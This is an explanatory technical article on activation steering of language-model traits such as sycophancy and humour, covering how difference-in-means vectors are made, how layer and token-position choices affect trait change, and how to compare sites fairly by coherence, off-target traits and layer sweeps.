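# Choosing Layers and Token Positions for Trait Steering to Limit Side Effects

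## What trait steering changes inside a language model

Trait steering makes a language model more or less sycophantic, humorous or extraverted, for example, without requiring retraining or a new prompt. While the model runs, an engineer adds a fixed list of numbers, called the steering vector, to the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally. The engineer has to choose which layers and which positions in the text to add the vector at. Both choices affect how much the trait changes and how much else changes with it.

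### How a transformer produces text

The models discussed here are transformers, which first turn each token (a word or piece of a word) into a vector. In GPT-2-XL, the 2019 model used in some of the first steering experiments, that vector has 1,600 numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers (32 in Llama-2-7B), and each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running total for each token is called the residual stream.

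Every layer makes two additions. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, write them like this, leaving out a rescaling step called layer normalisation:

m = h + Attention(h)

h_next = m + MLP(m)

Here h is the residual stream as it enters the layer, and m is its value halfway through the layer. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that processes each token separately, while attention moves information between tokens. Each layer has multiple attention heads running in parallel, and each head adds to the current token's stream a weighted mix of information from that token and the ones before it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

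An attention head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It then compares the current token's query with the keys of all tokens so far, and the more closely a token's key matches, the larger the share its value gets in the head's mix. Later tokens don't affect earlier ones, so a token's keys and values stay fixed once computed, and the model stores them in the KV cache. *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) describes generation as starting with a prefill phase, in which the model processes the prompt and fills the cache. The model then decodes one token at a time, comparing each new token's query with all the keys in the cache.

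### Making the vector and adding it

The most common recipe for a steering vector is the difference in means. Pick a layer, record the residual stream there while the model processes text that shows the trait, record it again for text that doesn't, and subtract the averages:

v = (1/|T|) Σ h(x) over x in T − (1/|N|) Σ h(x) over x in N

T is the set of texts with the trait, N is the set without it, and |T| and |N| are the numbers of texts in each. To steer, the engineer replaces the residual stream h at the chosen layer and tokens with

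h′ = h + αv

where α is the steering strength. A positive α pushes towards the trait and a negative one pushes away from it.

Suppose a model's residual stream had only two numbers. Three humorous responses give the vectors (5, 2), (6, 3) and (7, 1), with mean (6, 2). Three plain responses give (2, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 0), with mean (2, 1). The difference between the means is v = (4, 1). If a new token has the vector h = (2, 3), adding αv gives (4, 3.5) at α = 0.5, (10, 5) at α = 2 and (0, 2.5) at α = −0.5.

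Two features of this toy case also occur in real models. First, v has a 1 in its second place. If the first number tracked humour and the second tracked, say, casual wording, then the humorous responses also happened to be more casual, and adding v for humour would add some casualness too. Second, at α = 2 the first number reaches 10, while the funniest response in the sample only reached 7. The layers above therefore receive a value that none of the example texts produced.

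T and N usually come from the model itself. The usual pipeline for traits goes back to work on "persona vectors" by Chen and colleagues in 2025. As Izawa and colleagues describe it, researchers write five pairs of system prompts (the instructions that precede a conversation), with one prompt in each pair inducing the trait and the other suppressing it. They also write 20 questions that tend to bring the trait out, and put every question to the model under every prompt, which makes 200 combinations. They average the hidden states over all the tokens in each response, then take the difference in means. Izawa and colleagues test the vector on 20 further questions not used to make it.

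Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) used the same framework in *Steer Like the LLM* and add some detail. They sampled ten responses for each combination, which gave 1,000 with the trait prompts and 1,000 with the opposing ones. A second model judged the responses, and they discarded any that were incoherent or failed to follow their instruction. They describe the second set of prompts as eliciting the opposite behaviour, while Izawa and colleagues call it neutral. This small difference matters for the meaning of v, because "humorous minus plain" and "humorous minus dour" may be different directions.

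In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) built their vectors from multiple-choice questions instead of averaging over whole responses. Each question appeared twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the other letter, and they took the difference in activations at that one letter. The text before the letter is identical in the two versions, so most of what is unrelated to the behaviour cancels out. They then added the vector to every token of the response, so the position used to compute a vector and the positions where it is added can be chosen separately.

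### Why the place matters

A change at one layer goes through every layer above it. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) notes that the model computes all subsequent components and tokens from the steered activations. Suppose the toy model has one more layer, which adds to the second number any amount by which the first exceeds 7. This layer does nothing on ordinary text. Steering with α = 2 before it produces (10, 5), which the layer changes to (10, 8). Steering with the same vector and strength after the layer leaves the result at (10, 5).

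Heyman and Vandeputte compared the activations that steering produces with those produced by a prompt asking for the trait. They divided the gap between the two by the size of the prompt's own effect, so a score of 1 means that the steered activations are no closer to the prompted ones than unsteered activations are. For sycophancy in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, methods that steer at a single layer scored above 1 at that layer and below 1 in the layers after it. They interpret this as later layers partly undoing an unnatural change. If so, the model reworks a vector added at an early layer more than one added near the last layer, for better or worse.

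The vector also has to match the layer where it is added. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) took the difference between the activations for "Anger" and "Calm" at several depths of GPT-2-XL and added each version at layer 20. The version from layer 20 made the text plainly angrier. The version from the raw token embeddings, which no layer had yet processed, did almost nothing, and the one from layer 2 produced insults in some samples and compliments in others. These results come from reading sample completions, and the much smaller activations in early layers may explain part of the difference. Still, the results suggest that the layers between 2 and 20 compute most of what makes the vector effective.

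Attention also links tokens. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a fictional model that has one number per token. Given the prompt "I love dogs", they add 36 to the 20 at "I" as it enters layer 6. This doesn't immediately change the 5 at "dogs", but the final number at "dogs" is 15 instead of 12 because the layers that follow carry information over from "I". In their experiments, they counted only predictions from tokens they had not directly modified, so any effect they measured had to reach those tokens through attention.

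Steering a token also affects later tokens through the KV cache. If someone steers a token at layer 10, the keys and values that the model computes for that token above layer 10 all change, and they stay in the cache for the rest of the response. Every later token attends to them. Steering also changes which words the model picks, and those words become part of the text it continues from.

The effect of steering a token position depends on the layer. If an engineer steers only the prompt, at the output of the last layer, no later attention can carry the change to the response tokens. Steering any prompt token except the final one therefore has no effect on the response. The final one matters because the model predicts the first response token from it. If the engineer adds the same vector to the same prompt tokens halfway up the stack, attention in the later layers can carry the change to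 the response.

Steering every generated token means adding the vector at each step, on top of whatever earlier additions left in the cache. *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) argues that the effect can amplify across layers and time steps, making the method unstable and sensitive to its settings. This claim helps the paper's case for its own alternative, a single edit to the cache after the prompt. It also seems to conflict with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that later layers undo part of the change. But they measured activations on fixed responses, which leaves out any drift that builds up as a steered model writes its own text, so both effects could be real.

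### What goes wrong

The most visible side effect is incoherent text. When Turner and colleagues added a wedding vector to GPT-2-XL at a coefficient of 100, the model kept returning to weddings, but its sentences stopped making sense. Panickssery and colleagues also found that quality fell at large multipliers, according to both GPT-4's ratings and human readers, so they kept to a smaller range.

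The size of the steering vector can't fully explain the side effects. Turner and colleagues' anger vector, at its working strength, is nearly ten times as long as the activations it is added to, yet GPT-2-XL still wrote readable text. A random vector of the same length left the text about as coherent as no steering. Izawa and colleagues suggest that the problem lies in the residual stream, which collects the output of every earlier layer. A difference in means taken there therefore includes material unrelated to the trait, and a larger α amplifies that material too. The 1 in the second place of the toy vector represents this unrelated material, which in a real model is spread over thousands of dimensions.

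Steering can also weaken a model's knowledge, reasoning or ability to follow instructions. In an early test, Panickssery and colleagues asked their steered Llama 2 models ten questions from each of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, and found no significant change. However, a steered model can apparently still answer such questions when it can no longer write coherently, so MMLU can miss serious damage. Izawa and colleagues steered two models towards and away from six personas and used a judge model to rate coherence. For five of the six personas, the MMLU score moved by no more than 0.5%, even at strengths where the text had become incoherent. The exception was a persona that makes things up.

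Steering can also change off-target traits, which nobody meant to change. In an early example, Panickssery's 2023 post *Reducing sycophancy and improving honesty via activation steering*, she made a vector from 5,000 pairs of answers to opinion questions, where one answer agreed with the user and the other didn't, and applied it at layer 29 of Llama-2-7B. Although none of the questions had a correct answer, adding the vector lowered the model's score on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and subtracting it raised the score. Asked where fortune cookies originated, the model with the added vector answered that it was "of course, China". The side effect was welcome because she wanted a more honest model. A follow-up post, *Modulating sycophancy in an RLHF model via activation steering*, found the same link in the chat version of the model, where increasing sycophancy reduced factual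 accuracy.

Trait steering can have unwanted effects. Steering a model to stop deferring to mistaken users achieves little if the model also starts contradicting correct ones. *Playing Devil's Advocate*, a paper from the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, compares two ways of reducing sycophancy. Vectors for sceptical personas kept the model accurate when the user was right, but the standard contrastive vector for sycophancy did not.

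### The first disagreement over positions

Researchers differed from the start over which token positions to steer. Turner and colleagues' method, Activation Addition, used a single pair of short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", to compute a short sequence of vectors, one for each token position in the pair. They added these vectors to the activations of the user's prompt, starting at the first token. They kept this alignment throughout the paper, although their trials showed that steering later positions had a stronger effect and that changing the last one reliably broke the syntax.

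In her work on sycophancy, Panickssery added one vector to every token after the prompt. She reasoned that a vector averaged over a large set of positive and negative examples is less noisy and captures the behaviour more closely, so she saw less reason to expect it to work only at one particular position. She thought of it as a general push towards one class of outputs. This reasoning concerns what the vector represents and does not establish whether steering every response token does more or less damage than steering only some of them.

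## Comparing layers and positions at equal quality of text

The simplest way to compare two layers is to add the vector at each with the same strength and see which changes the trait more. *PERSONA* (2026) reports such a test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using ten vectors, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five personality trait. Each vector was added at layers 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 with α = 1. Layer 20 had the highest average trait score, about 71 out of 100, and was the best layer for eight of the ten vectors. But this only shows that layer 20 is the best of the five at α = 1. Layer 10 might have done as well at α = 2, with no more damage to the text.

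### Why a fixed strength misleads

The strength α multiplies v, which has a different length at each layer, so the same α adds vectors of different lengths. Heyman and Vandeputte found that a prompt asking for a trait shifts a response's activations further in later layers. A difference in means captures much the same gap, so its length probably grows with depth too. The length of a typical activation also varies by layer. Suppose v has length 2 at layer 5, where a typical activation has length 20, and length 15 at layer 20, where a typical activation has length 60. At α = 1, the added vector is 10% as long as a typical activation at layer 5 and 25% at layer 20.

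Rescaling the vector helps a little. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, steer personality with features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Before applying α, they multiply each feature's direction by the highest value the feature reached in training, which keeps the size of the change in line with what the model normally produces. When v is a difference in means, one can also argue for leaving α at 1, because at any layer, adding v once moves the average activation without the trait exactly onto the average with it. Neither approach makes the damage equal across layers, because the damage depends on how later layers process the change.

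Even at one layer, the same α can reduce coherence much more for one trait than for another. Izawa and colleagues print sample responses from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with the trait vector added and a system prompt that also asks for the trait. At α = 1, a passionate response scored 91.9 for coherence and a humorous one scored 45.6. The gap is large, though these are single responses to different questions.

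Comparing token positions raises a similar problem. If a prompt has 50 tokens and the response has 200, prompt-only steering adds the vector 50 times and full-sequence steering adds it 250 times. If full-sequence steering moves the trait further, this might just be because it is a larger intervention. A fair test allows a larger α for prompt-only steering.

Izawa and colleagues allowed for this when they compared five sites inside the model. They tried strengths up to 10 at most sites but up to 14 where they steered only a few attention heads, because the trait score rose more slowly there. If the score still hadn't peaked, they went higher. However, they had picked the layer for those heads with an earlier sweep that used α = 2.5 at every layer, so that step has the same weakness as the *PERSONA* test.

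### The trait score at coherence 80

The remedy is to try several strengths at each site (a layer together with a set of token positions), score the trait and the coherence at each strength, and compare trait scores at the same coherence. Izawa and colleagues score coherence with the same judge (GPT-4.1-mini) and the same instructions as Heyman and Vandeputte. A score of 0 means the text makes no sense, 50 means it rambles, and 100 means the model clearly understood the question and shows no confusion. The instructions tell the judge not to mark an answer down for being wrong.

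Heyman and Vandeputte report the trait score at a coherence of 80. To find it, they start with a range of strengths from 0 to 10 and test the middle, α = 5. If the average coherence is above 80, they keep the upper half of the range, and otherwise they keep the lower half. They then test the middle of what remains, and stop once the range is narrower than 0.01, which takes ten halvings. Finally, they take the two tested settings with coherence just above and just below 80 and draw a straight line between them:

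t₈₀ = t_a + (c_a − 80) / (c_a − c_b) × (t_b − t_a)

Here t_a and c_a are the trait and coherence scores of the setting with coherence just above 80, and t_b and c_b are those of the setting with coherence just below 80. Suppose a site gives a trait score of 60 at coherence 84 and a trait score of 80 at coherence 76. Coherence 80 is halfway between the two, so the estimated trait score there is 60 + 0.5 × 20 = 70. This site is better than one that scores 55 at coherence 80, even if the other site reaches a trait score of 90 at its strongest setting.

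This search relies on coherence falling steadily as α rises. If coherence dips and then recovers, the search can discard the half of the range that contains the better setting. Testing a few widely spaced values of α first would reveal a dip.

The choice of 80 as the coherence level also matters, because a different level can change the ranking. Heyman and Vandeputte also compared methods at the coherence that prompting achieves, which is a stricter standard, since every steering method scored lower there. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, they tested a difference in means and a vector trained to make trait-showing responses more likely, each added to the response tokens at the same single layer. At coherence 80, the difference in means scored 74.8 and the trained vector 70.9. At the coherence of prompting, the difference in means scored 34.8 and the trained vector 52.3, so the ranking reversed. Two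 layers could easily swap places in the same way. Someone who needs near-perfect text should compare layers and positions at coherence 90 or 95, and a published comparison should ideally show scores across the whole range of coherence.

Very different sets of responses can also average 80. Every response might score 80, or four in five might score 100 while the fifth is gibberish and scores 0. The second case is much worse for a product used by the public. Reporting the share of responses that score below 50 requires no extra judging, since every response already has a score.

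### The averaged frontier score

Izawa and colleagues average over a range of coherence levels instead of choosing one. They argue that the curves for different sites often bend back and cross, which makes a comparison at a single level unstable. For each coherence level c, they take the highest trait score that the site reaches with coherence of at least c:

t_P(c) = max { t′ : (t′, c′) is a tested setting and c′ ≥ c }

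They then average t_P(c) over all levels from a floor τ, which they set to 80, up to c_max:

Score = 1 / (c_max − τ) × ∫ t_P(c) dc, from τ to c_max

c_max is the lowest of the sites' maximum coherence values, so that every site has a score across the whole range.

Suppose the first site above has one more setting, with a trait score of 30 at coherence 94, and that c_max is 90. For levels from 80 to 84, the best qualifying setting has a trait score of 60. For levels from 84 to 90, only the setting with a score of 30 qualifies. The frontier score is therefore (4 × 60 + 6 × 30) / 10 = 42. The setting with coherence 76 isn't included, although it contributed to the 70 in the earlier calculation. The same site scores 70 by one method and 42 by the other, so numbers from the two papers aren't comparable.

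The frontier score also depends on which sites are in the comparison. If the researchers add a poor site that never gets above coherence 86, c_max falls to 86 and the first site's score rises to (4 × 60 + 2 × 30) / 6 = 50, although the first site has not changed. The score can therefore rank sites within one experiment, but it is a poor measure of how strongly a site moves a trait in absolute terms. The trait score at a fixed coherence is easier to interpret for that purpose.

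### Why standard benchmarks miss the collapse

Comparing sites at equal MMLU or equal perplexity would be easier, since neither measure needs a judge. But either measure can remain good when the text is already ruined, as MMLU did in the experiments by Izawa and colleagues, probably because an MMLU question needs only a one-letter answer, which leaves a steered model no room to become incoherent. One of their responses steered toward humor, on how to recycle household items, had a coherence score of 2.2 at α = 2 and consisted largely of the word "like", but a model in that state may still pick the right letter.

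Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so lower is better. Izawa and colleagues computed it by running the steered text through the unsteered model. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, perplexity rose by similar amounts whether they amplified or suppressed a trait, although coherence fell much faster when they amplified it. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity followed coherence more closely but still not exactly. Repetition may be part of the problem, because a word that has already appeared ten times in a row is easy to predict. Good text can also have high perplexity, as when a joke is meant to be surprising.

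*Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time* (2026) plots personality scores against perplexity and finds that its method gets higher scores than simpler steering at any given perplexity. Comparing whole curves is the right approach, but equal perplexity doesn't guarantee equally readable text.

IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, such as avoiding commas. Izawa and colleagues saw a modest decline in IFEval scores, but coherence collapsed at smaller steering strengths, so the decline came too late to warn of the collapse.

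A fluent summary with an invented fact could get a high coherence score, because the judge's instructions tell it to ignore correctness. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries of conversations, news articles and scientific papers, and describe text as breaking down in two stages. The model first invents facts that suit the steering, and at larger strengths it starts to repeat words linked to the steering direction. Invention was more common when they steered sentiment than when they steered readability. MMLU and other factual tests are therefore still worth running, though they don't measure whether the text makes sense. For summaries, comparing the output with the source article would be more direct.

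### Amplifying and suppressing need separate tests

Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying a trait broke the text at smaller strengths than suppressing it, and that coherence then fell more steeply with further amplification. This held for all six traits in both models. They suggest that amplification pushes the model towards text it would rarely write, while suppression pushes it back towards its usual style. Suppression still damaged the text when it was too strong.

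Results from Braun and colleagues fit this explanation. They steered Llama 3 8B, a model trained not to produce toxic text, towards toxicity and towards positive or negative sentiment. Quality fell substantially when they steered towards toxicity at strengths above 1. When they steered sentiment, the model's summaries matched the reference summaries about equally well at strengths between −1.5 and 1.5. Strong steering also harmed larger models less than smaller ones, so a strength that is safe for one model may be too high for a smaller model from the same family.

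A site therefore needs its own range of strengths in each direction, and a layer that suppresses sycophancy cleanly may not be the best one for adding humour. How much steering can raise a trait also depends on how strongly the unsteered model shows it. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) ranks 19 traits in one model by how much steering at the best layer raised them. Hostile or exaggerated traits such as anger rose a lot, while traits that the model already showed by default, such as talkativeness, had little room to rise. A trait score of 70 is therefore hard to interpret without the unsteered model's score.

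### Measuring off-target traits

Equal coherence doesn't rule out changes in other traits. Steering for humor at one layer could produce fluent, funny text that also flatters the user. To check for this, the researchers need to steer one trait at a time and score every trait on their list. The numbers in the table below are invented. They show the change in score from the unsteered model when each vector is at the strength that gives a coherence of 80.

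| Vector added | Sycophancy | Humour | Extraversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | +40 | +3 | +12 |
| Humour | +6 | +45 | +20 |
| Random | +1 | +2 | +8 |

The random vector shows what steering does regardless of direction. It raises extraversion by 8 points, so only about 12 of the 20 points in the humour row seem specific to the humour vector. The 12 points in the sycophancy row exceed the random result by only 4, which could easily be noise.

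The random control vector usually has the same length as the real vector, but Turner and colleagues found that a random vector of the same length barely hurt coherence. *Angular Steering* (2025) reports a similar result for a method that rotates activations instead of adding to them. Rotating in a random plane had little or no effect in five of six models, and in the sixth, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, behaviour changed erratically. If the real vector damages the text and the random one doesn't, any trait change caused by the damage will look like an effect of the real vector's direction. Izawa and colleagues noticed that their incoherent responses often contained whole words in capitals, especially for the passionate, humorous and sycophantic personas, and a judge might mistake the capitals for extraversion. Raising the random vector's strength until the text's coherence also drops to 80 would reveal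 trait changes caused by damage. Several random vectors are better than one, because a single one may happen to point close to a trait's direction.

If steering at a layer barely changes humour, it will probably barely change anything else, so the layer will appear in the table to have few side effects. Researchers should therefore also compare layers' off-target changes at strengths that give the same gain in the target trait.

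Predicting the table from the angles between vectors seems unreliable. Braun and colleagues found that steering a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model towards toxicity also made its summaries more negative, while steering sentiment had no significant effect on toxicity. The angle between two vectors is the same whichever one is used for steering, so it can't explain this difference on its own. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* reaches a similar conclusion about steering two traits at once. Some pairs with very similar vectors interfered with each other, and the paper recommends measuring the interactions.

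A short search found no study that measures off-target traits separately for each layer or token position. Braun and colleagues steered middle-to-late layers and found little effect on unrelated properties apart from the link between toxicity and sentiment. Izawa and colleagues compared sites carefully for coherence but scored only the trait they were steering. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compares many behaviours, but its breakdown by behaviour compares steering with prompting, so it helps with deciding which traits to steer but not where to steer them. Steering raised hallucination scores by over 60 points more than prompting did, and it did 40 to 60 points worse at imitating Marie Curie or a doctor.

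*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) introduces SteerScope, a set of tests that covers language quality, task ability, safety and reliability alongside the intended effect. The paper finds that the intended effect and the side effects generally both grow as steering strength increases. This is another reason to compare layers along a whole curve, because a layer may have small side effects only because steering there is weak.

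### What a full search costs

Comparing sites properly takes many responses. Suppose a model has 28 layers, and a researcher wants to test four position schemes at seven strengths, with 200 responses per setting. Heyman and Vandeputte use the same number, ten responses to each of 20 questions. The full grid needs

28 × 4 × 7 × 200 = 156,800 responses

for a single trait. Each response needs two scores from the judge, one for the trait and one for coherence, which makes 313,600 judgements.

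A staged search is far cheaper. The researcher first tests every fourth layer with one position scheme, then tests all four schemes at the best layer:

7 × 7 × 200 + 4 × 7 × 200 = 9,800 + 5,600 = 15,400 responses

This is about a tenth of the full grid. According to Izawa and colleagues, Chen and colleagues also searched every fourth layer in their persona-vector work. This spacing could miss a narrow peak, and testing the three layers on each side of the best layer would require another 8,400 responses.

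A more serious risk is that the staged search assumes the best layer is the same for every position scheme. This is doubtful because prompt-only steering can affect the response only through attention in later layers. A layer chosen by steering the response may be too late for prompt-only steering, which would make the comparison unfair. To test the assumption, the researcher could repeat the seven-layer sweep with prompt-only steering. This would bring the total to 25,200 responses, still less than a sixth of the grid. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* asks researchers to report how much computation their searches use and justify any shortcuts, so they should state this assumption.

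Scoring off-target traits requires more judgements but no new responses. With ten traits and coherence to score, each response needs eleven judgements, so it makes sense to fill in the off-target table only for the few best settings, the unsteered model, and the random vectors.

### Held-out questions and judge error

Izawa and colleagues test vectors on new questions, as do Heyman and Vandeputte, so a vector can't score well just by capturing something peculiar to the questions used to build it. But when many sites are compared, the best score may still be partly luck. Suppose the trait scores of individual responses have a standard deviation of 25. The average of 200 independent responses then has a standard error of about 1.8. If all 112 combinations of layer and position scheme were equally good, the highest-scoring one would still come out about 4.5 points above the average. The real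 error is probably larger, because ten responses to the same question tend to resemble each other.

A third set of questions solves this. The researcher makes the vector with the first set, chooses the site and strength with the second, and reports results from the third. Heyman and Vandeputte similarly separated traits, tuning their methods' settings on apathy and humour and then testing on evil, sycophancy and hallucination.

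The strength should stay fixed for the third set too. Researchers get a trait score at coherence 80 by adjusting α until coherence reaches 80, but a deployed model has to run at a strength chosen beforehand. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) therefore requires a method to control the behaviour, preserve the model's usefulness and withstand changes to the input at one fixed setting. If coherence on the new questions is 72, the researcher should report 72 and not retune.

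The judge also makes mistakes. Izawa and colleagues showed three people pairs of responses and asked which one showed more of the trait, or which was more coherent. The people agreed with the judge 92.8% of the time on traits and 91.7% on coherence, where guessing would give 50%. However, every pair combined a response the judge had scored above 80 with one it had scored between 10 and 30. This is good evidence that the judge can tell readable text from badly broken text. Comparing layers at coherence 80 requires it to tell 78 from 82, a much harder task that the study didn't test.

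If the judge rates everything four points too high, the sites are actually being compared at 76, but their ranking probably won't change. If it overrates only text with the kind of damage that one layer causes, that layer gains an unfair advantage. Using the same judge in several papers doesn't fix this, because they would all share the error. A better check would be to have people compare responses from the two or three best sites at the chosen strengths, without knowing which site produced which response.

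## Choosing one layer with a sweep

In a layer sweep, an engineer adds the steering vector at one layer at a time, measures the result and keeps the layer that did best. In most published sweeps, the best layer is somewhere in the middle of the model. The exact layer depends on the model and, to a lesser extent, the trait, so a layer number from a paper about another model is only a starting guess.

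### The steps of a sweep

The engineer starts by making a vector for every layer. This takes little more compute than making one, because a single pass over the example texts computes the residual stream at all layers. The engineer then adds each vector to the residual stream at the layer it came from. Some papers count layers from 0 and others from 1, so their numbers for the same layer can differ by one.

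With too few examples, the vectors are noisy and a good layer can look bad. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) compares vectors made from small samples with one made from 500 pairs, at layer 13 of Llama-2-7B-Chat. For most of the 36 datasets, 150 pairs were enough for a cosine similarity above 0.95, where 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, saw little improvement beyond about 100 examples. They also found that, at a strength of 2, a vector made from a single pair cut the MMLU score of Llama 3 70B by 60%, while one made from 55 pairs cut it by about 7%.

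Next comes a coarse test, at every third or fourth layer, or at every layer if each test is cheap. A fixed α is a bigger push at some layers than at others, so Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, measures the dose relative to the activations at the layer:

η = |α| × ‖v‖ / r

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector and r is the average length of an unsteered activation at that layer. If v is 10% as long as a typical activation at layer 5 and 25% as long at layer 20, as in the earlier example, a dose of η = 0.2 requires α = 2 at layer 5 and α = 0.8 at layer 20. Testing two or three doses per layer is better than testing one, since layers can respond differently to a larger dose.

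The engineer then tests every layer near the best one at more strengths, picks a layer and a strength, and tests that setting once on new questions. These questions should resemble what the model will face in use, because steering that works on multiple-choice questions may not work on others. Hao and colleagues steered Llama 3 models successfully on multiple-choice questions like those used to build the vectors. But when they wrote 540 new questions, some offering a choice and some open-ended, steering made no obvious difference to the answers.

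### The early sweeps

In 2023, Panickssery and colleagues swept every layer of two Llama 2 chat models, using strengths of 1 and −1 and 50 multiple-choice questions for each of seven behaviours. The effect peaked at layer 13 in the 7-billion-parameter model and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter model. They used the same 50 questions to choose the layer and to report the effect, which probably overstates the effect a little. But the effect peaked at nearly the same layers across behaviours, so the choice of layer is unlikely to be due to luck.

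*Analyzing the Generalization and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) improves on this design by choosing the layer on separate validation questions. It also tests seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fits a line to the results. The line's slope, which the paper calls steerability, is how much the preference for the trait answer rises per unit of strength. Layer 13 was again the best for most behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat.

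Some behaviours barely responded at layer 13. To check whether they had a different best layer, the researchers repeated the sweep for the behaviours with the worst results, and the best layer stayed the same for almost all of them. If a trait doesn't move at the layer that works for others, trying more layers will probably not help. The same paper found that, in many datasets, nearly half of the individual questions had a negative slope, meaning that steering pushed the answer the wrong way. A sweep finds the best layer on average, which may not be the best layer for a particular prompt.

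Hao and colleagues also used strengths of 1 and −1 for their layer sweeps, and write that they chose them arbitrarily because they expected the pattern to hold at other strengths. Their data give some reason to doubt this. In Llama 3 8B, the effect increased up to a strength of about 2, then fell as the text turned to gibberish. In the 70B model, it increased up to about 6. A strength of 1 is therefore about half of the useful range in the 8B model and about a sixth in the 70B model, and neither sweep shows how the layers compare near the limit.

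### The PERSONA sweep

All of these sweeps used multiple-choice questions. The *PERSONA* test of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct is closer to ordinary use because a judge model scored written responses. The table shows its average trait scores for the ten vectors and separate scores for three of the traits. The top row comes from the paper's results at α = 0.

| Layer | Mean of ten traits | Careless | Nervous | Calm |
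| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 49.4 | 2.8 | 13.0 | 96.1 |
| 5 | 50.5 | 3.6 | 14.1 | 96.6 |
| 10 | 53.0 | 9.0 | 17.2 | 96.5 |
| 15 | 56.9 | 15.6 | 19.5 | 96.3 |
| 20 | 71.4 | 84.4 | 45.5 | 96.5 |
| 25 | 56.7 | 17.5 | 21.2 | 96.5 |

Steering at layer 20 raised the mean by 22 points, compared with 7.5 at layer 15 and almost no change at layer 5. Layer 20 was best for every trait except calm and dependable. The model already showed those two traits almost fully, and the layers differed by less than half a point on them. Excluding carelessness shrinks layer 20's lead over layer 15 from 14.5 points to 8.4.

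*PERSONA* adds αv to the residual stream, where v is the raw difference in means. The paper doesn't rescale v to make layers comparable, so layer 20 could score highest partly because its vector is longer. The layer test also reports trait scores but no coherence scores, so steering at layer 20 could produce less coherent text than steering at other layers.

The paper's other results suggest that vector length could matter a lot. When the strength α rose from 1 to 2, the score for nervousness rose from 45.6 to 96.8. If layer 15 responds as steeply, a somewhat larger α might raise its score from 19.5 to well above layer 20's score at α = 1. The sweep's spacing also left layers 16 to 19 and 21 to 24 untested. Raj swept the same model and chose layers 17 to 19, so the peak may be slightly below layer 20.

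### Two stages in *How Far Can You Steer?*

Raj ran the sweep on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, for seven behaviours including sycophancy, refusal and hallucination. Each question has one answer that shows the behaviour and one that doesn't, and B is the average probability the model assigns to the answer that shows it. Before steering, Raj rescaled the seven behaviours' vectors to equal length within each layer.

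The coarse stage tests every layer at α = 1 and α = −1 and finds the one with the largest B(+1) − B(−1). The fine stage tests the nine layers centred on that one, each at nine strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5. For each of the nine layers, Raj adds the largest rise in B at any positive strength to the largest fall at any negative strength, then picks the layer with the highest total. In a model with 32 layers, the two stages need 118 steered settings if the engineer reuses the coarse results, compared with 256 for testing every layer at every strength.

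Adding the rise and the fall in B together can favor the wrong layer for someone who wants to steer in only one direction. Suppose B is 0.50 without steering. At layer 12, steering can raise it to 0.70 or lower it to 0.35, for a total change of 0.35. At layer 14, steering can raise it to 0.78 but lower it only to 0.45, for a total of 0.33. The rule selects layer 12, but layer 14 is better for someone who only wants to amplify the trait. They should rank the layers by the rise alone.

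The best layers in the sweep were 11 to 13 in Llama 2, 12 to 16 in Llama 3.1, 13 to 15 in Mistral and 17 to 19 in Qwen2.5. Within a model, the best layer varied little between behaviours. In Mistral, layer 13 was best for six of the seven behaviours.

With the layer fixed, Raj looks for the steering strength that changes the behaviour most while keeping the loss of accuracy within a set limit on three multiple-choice benchmarks: MMLU, ARC-Challenge (science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing how an everyday event continues). The limits are 1, 3 and 5 percentage points. Raj calls the result a behaviour–capability frontier because it shows the most steering available within each limit. Raj then tests every chosen setting on new questions without further tuning.

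The average behavioural gain was almost the same on new questions (0.124) as on the questions used for selection (0.125). Preserving ability was harder. When the allowed loss of ability was 1 point, the best choice in 32 of 56 cases was not to steer at all, and only 9 of the other 24 settings passed both the behaviour and the ability tests on new questions. With 3 points allowed, 40 of 55 settings passed both, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did.

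Part of the poor result at 1 point, and so part of the jump from 1 point to 3, is probably due to statistical uncertainty. A setting passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for its change in accuracy stays above −1 point, and each benchmark has at most 1,500 questions. Suppose steering does no net harm but changes whether the model is right on 4% of questions, half for the better and half for the worse. The interval would then extend about 1 point either side of the measured change, so this harmless setting would fail about half the time on a single benchmark. Raj acknowledges that the strict budget is sensitive to this kind of uncertainty.

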